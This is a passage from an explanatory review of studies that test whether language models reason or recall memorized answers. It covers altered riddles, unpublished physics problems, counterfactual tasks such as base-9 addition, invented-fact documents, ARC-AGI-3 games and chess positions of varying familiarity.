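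It is less clear that the open-weight models failed to reason. Models read tokens, so they have trouble reassembling text that is split into single letters or runs down a column. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text wound back and forth across the rows of a grid and 65% when it wound up and down the columns, though the mathematics was identical. A wrong answer may therefore reflect trouble reading the problem rather than solving it. Some models also wrote at great length without making progress, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it hit the length limit.

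Golikov and colleagues ran a second test with ordinary text, so the models had nothing to decode. They asked each model to solve several unrelated problems in a row and scored only the last. All the open-weight models got worse as the number of earlier problems grew, and the proprietary models were less affected. Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's earlier working, which continues to draw some of its attention. The test shows that reasoning can suffer even when there is nothing to decode. But it doesn't show how much of the loss on disguised text was due to decoding, because solving a long run of problems is a different task from reading garbled text.

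A small drop also doesn't show that a model reasoned its way to the answer. The competition problems were already public, so a model could have restored the original wording and then recalled the solution. GPT-5.4's result is good evidence that it can follow a decoding rule, but weaker evidence about whether it recalled its answers or reasoned them out.

### Riddles with the trick removed

The most convincing of these studies changed the meaning of the questions and gave them to people as well as models. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

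Each of the nine models answered every question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. In 90.8% of their errors on look-alikes, they had invented a trick. The 100 human participants, by contrast, averaged 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the look-alikes. The edits had made the questions easier for people, so greater difficulty is a poor explanation for the models' lower scores on them.

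Fascendini and colleagues also tested directly for memorization by giving each model the first 40% of the words of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models and how many of the 30 riddles each reproduced almost exactly.

| | Riddles reproduced | Genuine riddles | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
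| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them, but this may be because stronger models are better at both. Comparisons within pairs give clearer evidence. For each standard deviation by which a model's recall of a riddle was closer, its odds of answering correctly were 1.43 times as high on that riddle but 0.76 times as high on the matching look-alike. Wrongly giving the remembered answer to the look-alike would produce this pattern, but greater difficulty would not.

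Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception, because it had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but usually detected that the trick had been removed. A model can evidently store an answer and still check whether it applies. Similarly, the chess grandmasters were the players least often misled by a familiar checkmate.

The comparison with people is not quite even. Each person answered three riddles and three look-alikes in one sitting and may have realized that some questions had no trick, while the models saw each question separately. The models also had to answer without a reasoning mode and explain their answers in one sentence. In addition, people who ask questions that sound like riddles usually want clever answers. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be sensible given the models' training data, but argue that a model that does so still isn't checking what the question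 requires.

### Problems with no published answer

An evaluator can also use questions whose answers nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert on the topic could typically solve one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Without web search it got 46. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 both with and without web search.

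Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but when the specialists checked, they found that Astra was right and their own solutions had errors. This is useful evidence against contamination, since a model that had seen those solutions would more likely have repeated the mistakes. Chandra and colleagues can't completely rule out leaks, because some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems. They also ran each agent only once, so a difference of three or four problems may be due to chance.

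The results rule out recall of the final answer fairly well, but not recall of the method. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its parameters, which is a meaning-altering edit at research level. In one case, the published calculation was for a five-dimensional spacetime and the new problem was for a four-dimensional one. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, even though they could look up the paper instead of relying on memory. Astra correctly adapted the formulas to four dimensions.

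Astra and Opus 5.5 also solved problems that depend on detailed formulas from papers they couldn't consult. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. So these scores reflect a great deal of retrieval, along with the models' ability to adapt what they retrieve and complete a long calculation without error.

Solving a problem that nobody had solved is stronger evidence of reasoning, because there was no worked solution to adapt. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, among those that AI agents have settled. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. It is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof found with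 Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Claude can't have remembered the proof reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), though it must have drawn on a great deal of remembered mathematics. It is harder to say how much of the reasoning was Claude's own, because Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

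After these results, nobody can dismiss a high score on a hazard evaluation by arguing that language models only repeat what they have read. But the score may still come from memory, because a model that can reason can also simply recall an answer it has memorized.

It is also uncertain how far this ability transfers to biology and chemistry. A computer can check a proof line by line, and each physics problem had one definite answer, but a failed experiment may have several plausible causes, and telling them apart may require another week in the laboratory. Chandra and colleagues note that even in physics a well-defined calculation comes late in the work, after someone has chosen the question and put it in a form that can be solved. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard.

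Specialists wrote the physics problems in terms that most other physicists would struggle to follow, and a professional mathematician steered the early work on the Riemann hypothesis. A beginner might not be able to pose such problems, so these successes are better evidence of what a model could add to an expert team than of how much it could help a novice.

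## What happens when the rules or facts of a task are changed?

A memorized method usually still works when a question is reworded or its numbers change, but not when the rules of the task change. Researchers use the term "counterfactual task" for a familiar task with changed rules, such as addition in base 9.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

The method goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a study first released in 2023. It tested four language models on 11 familiar tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed rules.

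We normally write numbers in base 10, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and makes each column worth ten times the one to its right. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, the 7 and 2 make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. The 2, 6 and carried 1 also make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again. Converting to base 10 confirms the answer. In base 9, 27 means two nines plus 7, or 25, and 62 means six nines plus 2, or 56. They add up to 81, which is nine nines, or 100 in base 9.

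Wu and colleagues describe a test question by the task f, the world w and the input x. Here f is addition, w is the base and x is 27 + 62. Changing the numbers in a question changes only x, while a counterfactual task keeps f and changes w. A model that has learned addition in general should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while one that has learned only a procedure for base 10 should do much worse in base 9.

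The other tasks included writing programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, drawing objects upside down, finding chords on a retuned guitar, and playing the card game SET with one rule reversed.

A low score might only mean that the model hadn't understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, which are simpler questions about the rule. In the chess task, which swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops, they asked where those pieces now start. In the programming task, they asked for the output of very short statements. For example, item 4 of "qrstu" is "u" in ordinary Python, which counts from 0, but "t" if counting starts from 1.

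The table shows results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which Wu and colleagues told to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual rules | Changed rules | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a program's output | Lists counted from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logical deduction | Premises that are false in reality | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
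| Placing objects by compass direction | North and south swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Recalling a note from a melody | Different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in SET | One rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

In the chess test, half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored barely higher than that on the version with swapped pieces, even though it always stated those pieces' starting positions correctly.

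GPT-4's accuracy seemed to depend more on how common a rule is than on how close it is to the usual one. When it didn't write out its steps, it got 82% of sums right in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 16 is, but people rarely use it.

When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9. Wu and colleagues interpret the smaller drop in base 10 as a sign of memorization. Memorization could plausibly explain the two-digit results, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and the training text is very unlikely to have contained the sums for most of them. GPT-4 probably had a working procedure for adding in base 10 that did not transfer well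 to base 9.

Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that the models had some general ability but often relied on "narrow, non-transferable procedures". They don't treat reasoning and reciting as alternatives, because models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed ones too.

### Would people do any better?

People also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Someone who adds fluently in base 10 will be slow and make mistakes in base 9. In Frensch and Sternberg's experiment, bridge experts lost part of their advantage when the structure of the game changed. Wu and colleagues respond with the hypothesis that people who perform badly at first could still get the right answer if they had enough time.

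Wu and colleagues also accept that GPT-4 may not have had a fair chance to work out the answers. Its score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when they put 16 worked examples in the prompt. Some of the original gap therefore reflected a lack of practice with the new rule, which also holds people back. The researchers stress that the gap did not close completely.

New rules can also make a task harder in itself. The sum 27 + 62 needs no carrying in base 10 but two carries in base 9. This example is unusual. Two random digits produce a carry almost as often in base 9 (44%) as in base 10 (45%), so extra carrying explains little of the fall from 98% to 39%. Added difficulty is harder to rule out in the melody task, because a musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it to the new one, which adds a step.

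Sometimes the new rule is too easy to undo. If a logic puzzle about dogs is rewritten to be about headphones, a model could change the headphones back into dogs and recall the solution. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be why models did fairly well on the logic task.

These scores are for models from 2023. Later work, such as *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), has also tested reasoning in counterfactual worlds, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of all 11 tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-6 Astra can rework a five-dimensional physics calculation for four dimensions, so it could presumably do arithmetic in base 9. But the 11 tasks have been public for three years, so a high score on them would now be weaker evidence of reasoning than in 2023.

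### Real documents with invented facts

A test that keeps the rules and changes the facts gives better evidence about newer models. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 documents on well-known subjects, mostly the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions about each. Every document also has 10 fictitious versions, in which invented people, places, organizations, dates and numbers replace the original ones, so the 1,200 original questions have 12,000 fictitious counterparts. Every prompt includes the document and tells the model to use nothing else.

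One fictitious document dates the liberation of "Velanthor" to 1938 and the formation of its "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" to 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. The answer is 11, which no model can have learned from history books.

Replacing details carelessly would turn many documents into nonsense, so each document has its own consistency rules. If the original reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the invented numbers must still add up. Events must stay in the same order, and people's lifespans must stay realistic. A program chose numbers that obeyed the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, rules and invented names, and 15 people checked its work, correcting almost half of the questions and answers. The team also searched the web to make sure the invented names didn't belong to anything real.

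For each question i, Tighidet and colleagues calculate a paired difference:

Δᵢ = (average score on the 10 fictitious versions) − (score on the real version)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If a model answers the real version correctly and gets 8 of the 10 fictitious versions right, Δᵢ is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The average of Δᵢ over many questions estimates how much accuracy the model loses when the facts are unfamiliar.

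Pairing matters because two separate sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Tighidet and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, CofCA, for comparing questions about real facts with a different set about invented facts. In MemoReason, the sentences and the steps needed to answer stay the same within each pair.

Each document has four types of question. One type asks for something stated in the text. The others require arithmetic, working with dates and durations, or another kind of inference. Each type has one question whose answer changes with the facts, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the model should say the document doesn't answer.

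Tighidet and colleagues found that all nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed. The drop was 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points across arithmetic, date and inference questions combined. The largest drop on a single question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inference questions.

| Model | All questions, real | All questions, fictitious | Change on reasoning questions with new answers (points) |
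|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | −6.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1% | 86.3% | −6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −6.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −8.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | −7.8 |

The effect was weaker on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, where only three models dropped significantly. Questions that the document didn't answer showed no consistent pattern.

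### Familiarity without recall

A model that ignored the document and answered from memory would often give the old, real answer to a fictitious question. Tighidet and colleagues measured how often models gave that answer and report a "shortcut rate" of only 1.0% to 3.2% on the reasoning questions.

In a follow-up experiment, Tighidet and colleagues calculate the share of wrong answers that match the old answer for each question, then average it over all questions, counting a question with no wrong answers as zero. The main figures fit the same formula, which makes the old answers look rarer than they may have been. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 2.0% over 300 questions is equivalent to six questions on which every wrong answer was the old one. With 10 versions of each question, that is at most about 60 of its 325 wrong answers, or just under a fifth. The same calculation gives a lower maximum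 for each of the other eight models. So at least four fifths of every model's errors were something other than the old answer, which counts against simple recall as the main cause.

The old answers may also have been rare because the questions were new, so a model was likely to have stored the facts behind them but not their answers. Models are more likely to have seen published grade-school math problems in training, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 often gave the old answers to such problems after their numbers were changed.

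Memory can help a reader without supplying the answer. A pupil reading about the Moon landings may already know which names belong to astronauts and which to spacecraft, and that Apollo 8 flew before Apollo 11. The pupil then has less to keep track of and is more likely to notice a misreading. If every name and date is invented, the pupil has to get all of this from the page. Answering a question takes the same steps, but the pupil has more chances to make a mistake. Familiarity may help language models in a similar way, though Tighidet and colleagues say their results don't identify the mechanism.

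Some of the gap probably has little to do with reasoning. All nine models also did worse when they only had to find a changed fact stated in the text, and for six of them the drop was significant. GPT-OSS 120B lost 7.8 points on these questions, almost as much as the 8.0 it lost on the reasoning questions. Invented names may be harder for a model to read and copy.

Tighidet and colleagues ran several tests to find the cause. In one, they kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, since a famous name might prompt a model to recall the old fact. The shortcut rate stayed low, between 2.0% and 3.2% in the four models. In another, they checked whether OLMo 3 7B Think lost more on documents whose names appeared more often in its training data, and found no clear relationship (correlation −0.10). However, all the documents were about well-known subjects, so a difference between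 famous and obscure names would have been hard to see.

Accuracy was often lowest when a document mixed real and invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% with 80% of the names and numbers replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. The difference is too small to prove anything, but we would expect it if remembered facts sometimes conflict with the text. Making GPT-OSS 20B reason longer did not remove its gap, which was 3.1 points at the lowest setting and 4.4 at the highest.

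These losses are small compared with what the models could still do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 89% of the 3,000 fictitious reasoning questions whose answers had changed, which it can't have done by recalling real facts. MemoReason therefore shows both that models do a good deal of reasoning and that familiar material helps them. But its documents supply all the facts needed for the answer, whereas in most hazard evaluations the model has to supply them. MemoReason also has no human comparison, so nobody knows whether people's scores would fall as much.

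### Games without instructions

Models in MemoReason can still use familiar rules of arithmetic and read the question. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark in which the model has to discover both the rules and the goal. It consists of small turn-based computer games on a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, see what changes, and try something else. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to teach the basic idea.

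The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as a picture of a key. They rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide. Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check this, the designers looked for a single program that could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

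Scores depend on how many actions a player needs, because a player who understands the rules should need fewer than one who tries everything. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

The foundation had reason to worry that models were relying on memory. It had kept the official test puzzles for the two earlier versions of the benchmark private, but the public examples were similar enough to them that developers could train on huge numbers of lookalikes. The report raises the suspicion that this happened, by accident or on purpose. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 wrote that the number 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. The benchmark usually uses those codes, but the prompt didn't mention them or name the benchmark. This looks like what Nwadike and colleagues call task contamination.

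Scores on the new games rose within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of losing them.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio (*GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). That score was on the adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

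The setup can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test. The Decoder reports that the test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. For GPT-6 Astra, the setup mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings on the standard setup, but from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one is closer to how people would use the model.

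Astra probably did not succeed by recalling known solutions, since the games that counted toward its score were not public. Its notes also give some evidence of how it played. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize based this comparison on about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles, and counted only those who finished the level.

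OpenAI may have trained its models on many games in this style, as the foundation suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles, and that practice could still have helped. But a player who has practised on hundreds of games still has to work out the rules of the next one if it really is different.

The March report argued that models reason well only in fields they know, while human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". Astra's results weaken the claim about models, and Schraagen's design experts had already shown, when they worked outside their own topic, that the claim about humans was too strong. ARC-AGI-3 can't show how a model would do in those experts' position, because its games deliberately exclude expert knowledge. The games also have fixed goals and always respond to the same action in the same way, which laboratory experiments often do not.

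## Do the chess experiments carry over to language models, and how do they compare with other tests?

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make expert knowledge useless, but in chess it matters a great deal, and players have published centuries of games and analysis. Because the same rules apply to positions that nobody has seen, researchers can give a language model both familiar and unfamiliar positions, much as psychologists did with human players. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic this way in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*.

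### Three sets of positions

They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Well-known positions come from standard openings. Each one occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Near-known positions come from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game. None is in the database, but most of the pieces are still on the board and many stand where they would in a normal opening.
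- Random positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They are playable, but would almost never arise in a real game.

The companies don't publish their training data, so Pleiss and colleagues had to assume that it covers the well-known positions and not the random ones. It is safe to assume that nearly all the random boards are absent from the data, since chess has roughly 10⁴³ possible positions.

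Each model received a position as a line of text and had to return the best move with a short reason. Letters in the line stand for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares, so "4K3" is a row with four empty squares, a white king and three more empty squares.

The chess engine Stockfish then scored the move by its centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn, and the loss is how much worse the player's position became:

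loss = min(max(0, value before the move − value after it), 1,000)

In one of the random positions, White is in check but has a pawn one step from becoming a queen. Moving the king out of check leaves White ahead by 324 centipawns, because Black can't stop the pawn. GPT-5, with moderate reasoning, instead captured a piece with its knight, a legal move that lost 992 centipawns and turned a lead of about three pawns into a deficit of nearly seven. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move is scored as a loss of 1,000, the same as getting checkmated.

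To compare familiar and unfamiliar positions, Pleiss and colleagues define a ratio:

R_gen = average loss on unfamiliar positions ÷ average loss on familiar positions

A model that plays equally well in known openings and on random boards has a ratio of 1. A model that loses 20 centipawns per move in known openings and 200 on random boards has a ratio of 10.

### Illegal moves on unfamiliar boards

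All the models did worse as the positions became less familiar. The table shows the two newest, at their lowest reasoning settings.

| | Well known | Near known | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 |

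Illegal moves account for most of the average loss on random boards. Each counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, and together they contribute 516 of Gemini's 729 centipawns and 720 of Claude's 830. Move quality was also poor. Even with illegal moves excluded, none of the three GPT models at their lowest settings did better on random boards than a program that picks legal moves at random.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. A knight moves the same way in every position, so a player who knows the rules should not break them more often in strange positions, even if good moves may be harder to find there.

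Much of the rise, however, involves the rule that a player in check must make a move that ends the check, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. The side to move is in check in 54% of the random positions, but in only 3.4% of the near-known and 0.4% of the well-known ones. Positions in check account for 57% to 97% of illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. Missing a check is a real failure to apply the rules, but the models had few chances to make that mistake in the familiar positions. When positions in check are excluded, the rise is smaller but still there. GPT-4o's illegal-move rate, for example, went from 32.7% on near-known boards to 51.7% on random ones.

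Claude's 72.0% also includes answers that were cut short. The researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of Claude's 500 answers on random boards reached that limit because it wrote out its reasoning instead of giving the short answer requested. Without those 200 answers, its rate is 54.3%, still about 25 times its rate in known openings.

R_gen is harder to interpret than the illegal-move rate. Dividing the losses in the table gives a ratio of 52 for Gemini and 24 for Claude, which makes Gemini look like the worse generalizer even though it played better on all three sets. A model that plays badly on every set can have a ratio close to 1. Pleiss and colleagues therefore say the ratio is meaningful only for a model that beats random play on familiar positions.

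That condition doesn't solve the problem for strong players. The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a specialist engine that learned by playing against itself. It made no illegal moves, and its average loss was below 54 centipawns on every set. But its average loss was almost 14 times as high on its worst set as on its best, because the loss on its best set was only 3.9 centipawns.

### Does reasoning only amplify memory?

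Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal and with moderate reasoning. They conclude that chains of written reasoning in current models act "primarily as amplifiers of memorization". The losses below are rounded, and some are calculated from the percentages they report.

| GPT-5 | Well known | Near known | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| Average loss, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
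| Relative reduction | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Tokens per position, moderate reasoning | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |

Their argument is based on the relative gains. The loss fell by the smallest percentage on random boards, where GPT-5 also used the most tokens. Each thousand tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% in known openings but by only 3.8% on random boards. R_gen rose from about 16 to about 25.

The order is different in centipawns. Reasoning reduced the loss per move by about 40 centipawns in known openings, 420 on near-known boards and 550 on random ones. Per thousand tokens, the reductions were about 12, 36 and 32 centipawns. The initial loss affects both measures, since a model that loses only 51 centipawns per move can't save 550, and a large percentage reduction is easier to reach when the initial loss is small.

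The illegal moves are better evidence against the claim. GPT-5 gave each move in two notations. In the one for which the paper gives full figures, moderate reasoning cut its rate of illegal moves on random boards from 65.0% to 12.4%. A program had just generated these boards, so GPT-5 could not have remembered moves for them. Nearly all the remaining errors involved check. GPT-5 still made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check, compared with 0.9% of the others.

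Reasoning brought the largest relative gain on the near-known boards, none of which is in the database. If it mainly helped a model retrieve known moves, we would also expect the largest relative gain to be in known openings. GPT-5 may have been recalling similar positions on the near-known boards, so this doesn't rule out a role for memory. But the results show only that reasoning left a large gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions, not that it worked mainly through recall.

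### Newer models and other kinds of chess

No one seems to have published results for the leading models of late 2026 on these three sets. ChessBenchLLM, a public leaderboard, tracks how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal in full games. The rate was 99.5% for GPT-6 Astra at its high reasoning setting (61 games), 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 (11 games) and 99.8% for one version of Gemini 4 (13 games). Three of the models that Pleiss and colleagues tested (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6) scored 92% to 93% with very little reasoning or none.

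These rates don't show how the newer models would do on random boards. GPT-5 at medium reasoning made no illegal moves in its 22 games on the leaderboard, but it made illegal moves on about one in eight random boards. ChessBenchLLM also gives models more help, including a drawing of the board, the moves so far and a second try after an illegal move.

Knowing which moves are legal is not enough to play well. In *LLM Chess* (2025), models could ask for a list of legal moves, but only the most powerful reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. Models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-6 Astra now has a ChessBenchLLM rating of about 2,000, on a scale where a player that moves at random is rated 400.

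Astra does much worse when the question about the position is unusual. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) gave it 12 problems that follow the ordinary rules but require retrograde analysis, which means working out what must have happened earlier in a game. Astra failed to give the right final answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. In one problem, it had to find a game that reached a given position in exactly 45 single moves. It said this was impossible because a pawn blocked a bishop's path, but the bishop could have passed before the pawn arrived.

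Pricope suggests that models have seen few worked explanations of such problems, but has not measured this. The failure rate also overstates the weakness, because he chose most of the 12 tasks after seeing Astra fail them. Before that selection, at least one of two attempts had failed on 47 of 58 tasks. That is still a high rate, but people compose these problems to be difficult, and there were no human results for comparison.

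### A small model that solves puzzles

A high score on new puzzles doesn't require general skill at chess either. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a small 25-million-parameter language model, only on chess positions and the best move in each. He tested it on 300 puzzles in which one side can force checkmate within three moves. The table shows how often each model found a correct move and how often its move was legal.

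| Model | Trained on | Correct | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzle version | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, engine-game version | 54,681 positions from engine games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, combined version | Both sets | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base (3 billion parameters) | Games, puzzles and writing about chess | 27.9% | 83.7% |

KinGPT also beat C1-4B, a chess-trained model with 4 billion parameters, by 70.3% to 53.6% across 20 types of puzzle. The two models were tested on different sets of puzzles, and Tang elsewhere gives C1-4B's average as 48.1%, but KinGPT is ahead on either figure. KinGPT did not match the best general models of the time. GPT-5 scored at least 80% on most of the same puzzle types in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026).

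Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT can't have recalled the test answers, because he removed the test positions from its training data. It seems to have learned patterns that carry over to new puzzles of the same kind, which is close to what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension. So a puzzle score well above ChessGPT's or C1-4B's can come from a very narrow skill. This doesn't prove that those two models got their scores the same way.

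The engine-game version had about 240 times fewer positions to learn from than the puzzle version, and it could not even make legal moves reliably. Its poor puzzle results may therefore come from too little data rather than from a failure of the skill to transfer from games to puzzles. Tang reports no test of the puzzle version on whole games or on ordinary positions from them.

### Human and model tests side by side

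Tests of people and tests of models share some ideas, but they differ in what they change, what they measure and what they compare the result with.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rebuild a shuffled board | Where the pieces stand | The set of pieces and the viewing time | Pieces placed correctly | Weaker players |
| People choose a move on a semi-random board | Where the pieces stand | The rules and the aim of the game | Quality of the move | Weaker players |
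| Pleiss and colleagues' three sets | Where the pieces stand and, on random boards, which pieces there are | The rules and the instructions | Centipawn loss and illegal moves | The same model in known openings, random legal moves, a chess engine |
| School mathematics with new numbers | Names and numbers | The method | Correct answers | The same model on the original questions |
| Addition in base 9 | A rule of the task | The operation and the written digits | Correct answers | The same model in base 10, and a check that it knows the new rule |

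The best-known human test, rebuilding a board from memory, has no direct counterpart for language models. A person sees the board for only a few seconds, but a model has the position in its prompt the whole time, so having it reproduce the board would mostly test copying. The closest published tests require a model to work out a position from a list of moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) does this on a large scale, but it tests how well a model keeps track of changes, not how much it takes in at a glance.

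Holding and Reynolds's semi-random boards are a closer match for Pleiss and colleagues' random positions, because both require the solver to choose a move on a playable but unfamiliar board. However, the human players saw a board, while the models had to work out where each piece stood from a line of text. An unusual position also produces an unusual string, which a model may split into less familiar tokens. Pleiss and colleagues did not test other ways of presenting the board, so some of the models' errors may come from misreading the position.

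The baselines differ even more. Psychologists usually gave the same boards to strong and weak players, so even if shuffling a board made it harder for everyone, the gap between the groups still showed how much expertise helped. Most model tests instead compare one model's results on two sets of questions, which may not be equally hard.

Pleiss and colleagues compared successive GPT models on the same positions, which is close to the design of the human experiments. In known openings, the average loss fell by about 70% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by about 70% again from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. On random boards, it fell by only 9% and 6% over the same two steps. This resembles the memory experiments, in which a master's large advantage on real positions nearly disappeared on shuffled ones. But in Holding and Reynolds' experiment, strong players still chose better moves than weaker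 players on unfamiliar boards. Newer GPT models showed little of that advantage with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5 did much better when given more time to reason.

### Familiar pieces of unfamiliar material

Changing the material rarely removes everything familiar. Shuffled boards still contain a few common pairs of pieces, which helps masters remember these boards slightly better. A familiar feature misled GPT-3.5 on the random board where White's pawn was one step from becoming a queen. The model tried to promote the pawn, which is usually a strong move but was illegal because White was in check.

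The same thing happens in tests of language. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examined MNLI, a benchmark in which models judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. Models can often answer correctly even after researchers delete words that should be necessary. To test whether the models had memorized the items, the researchers wrote 168 new ones in the style of MNLI and 148 without MNLI's usual verbal cues. With the nouns removed, eight models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the new MNLI-style items, nearly as much as on MNLI itself, and 37% to 57% on the items without cues.

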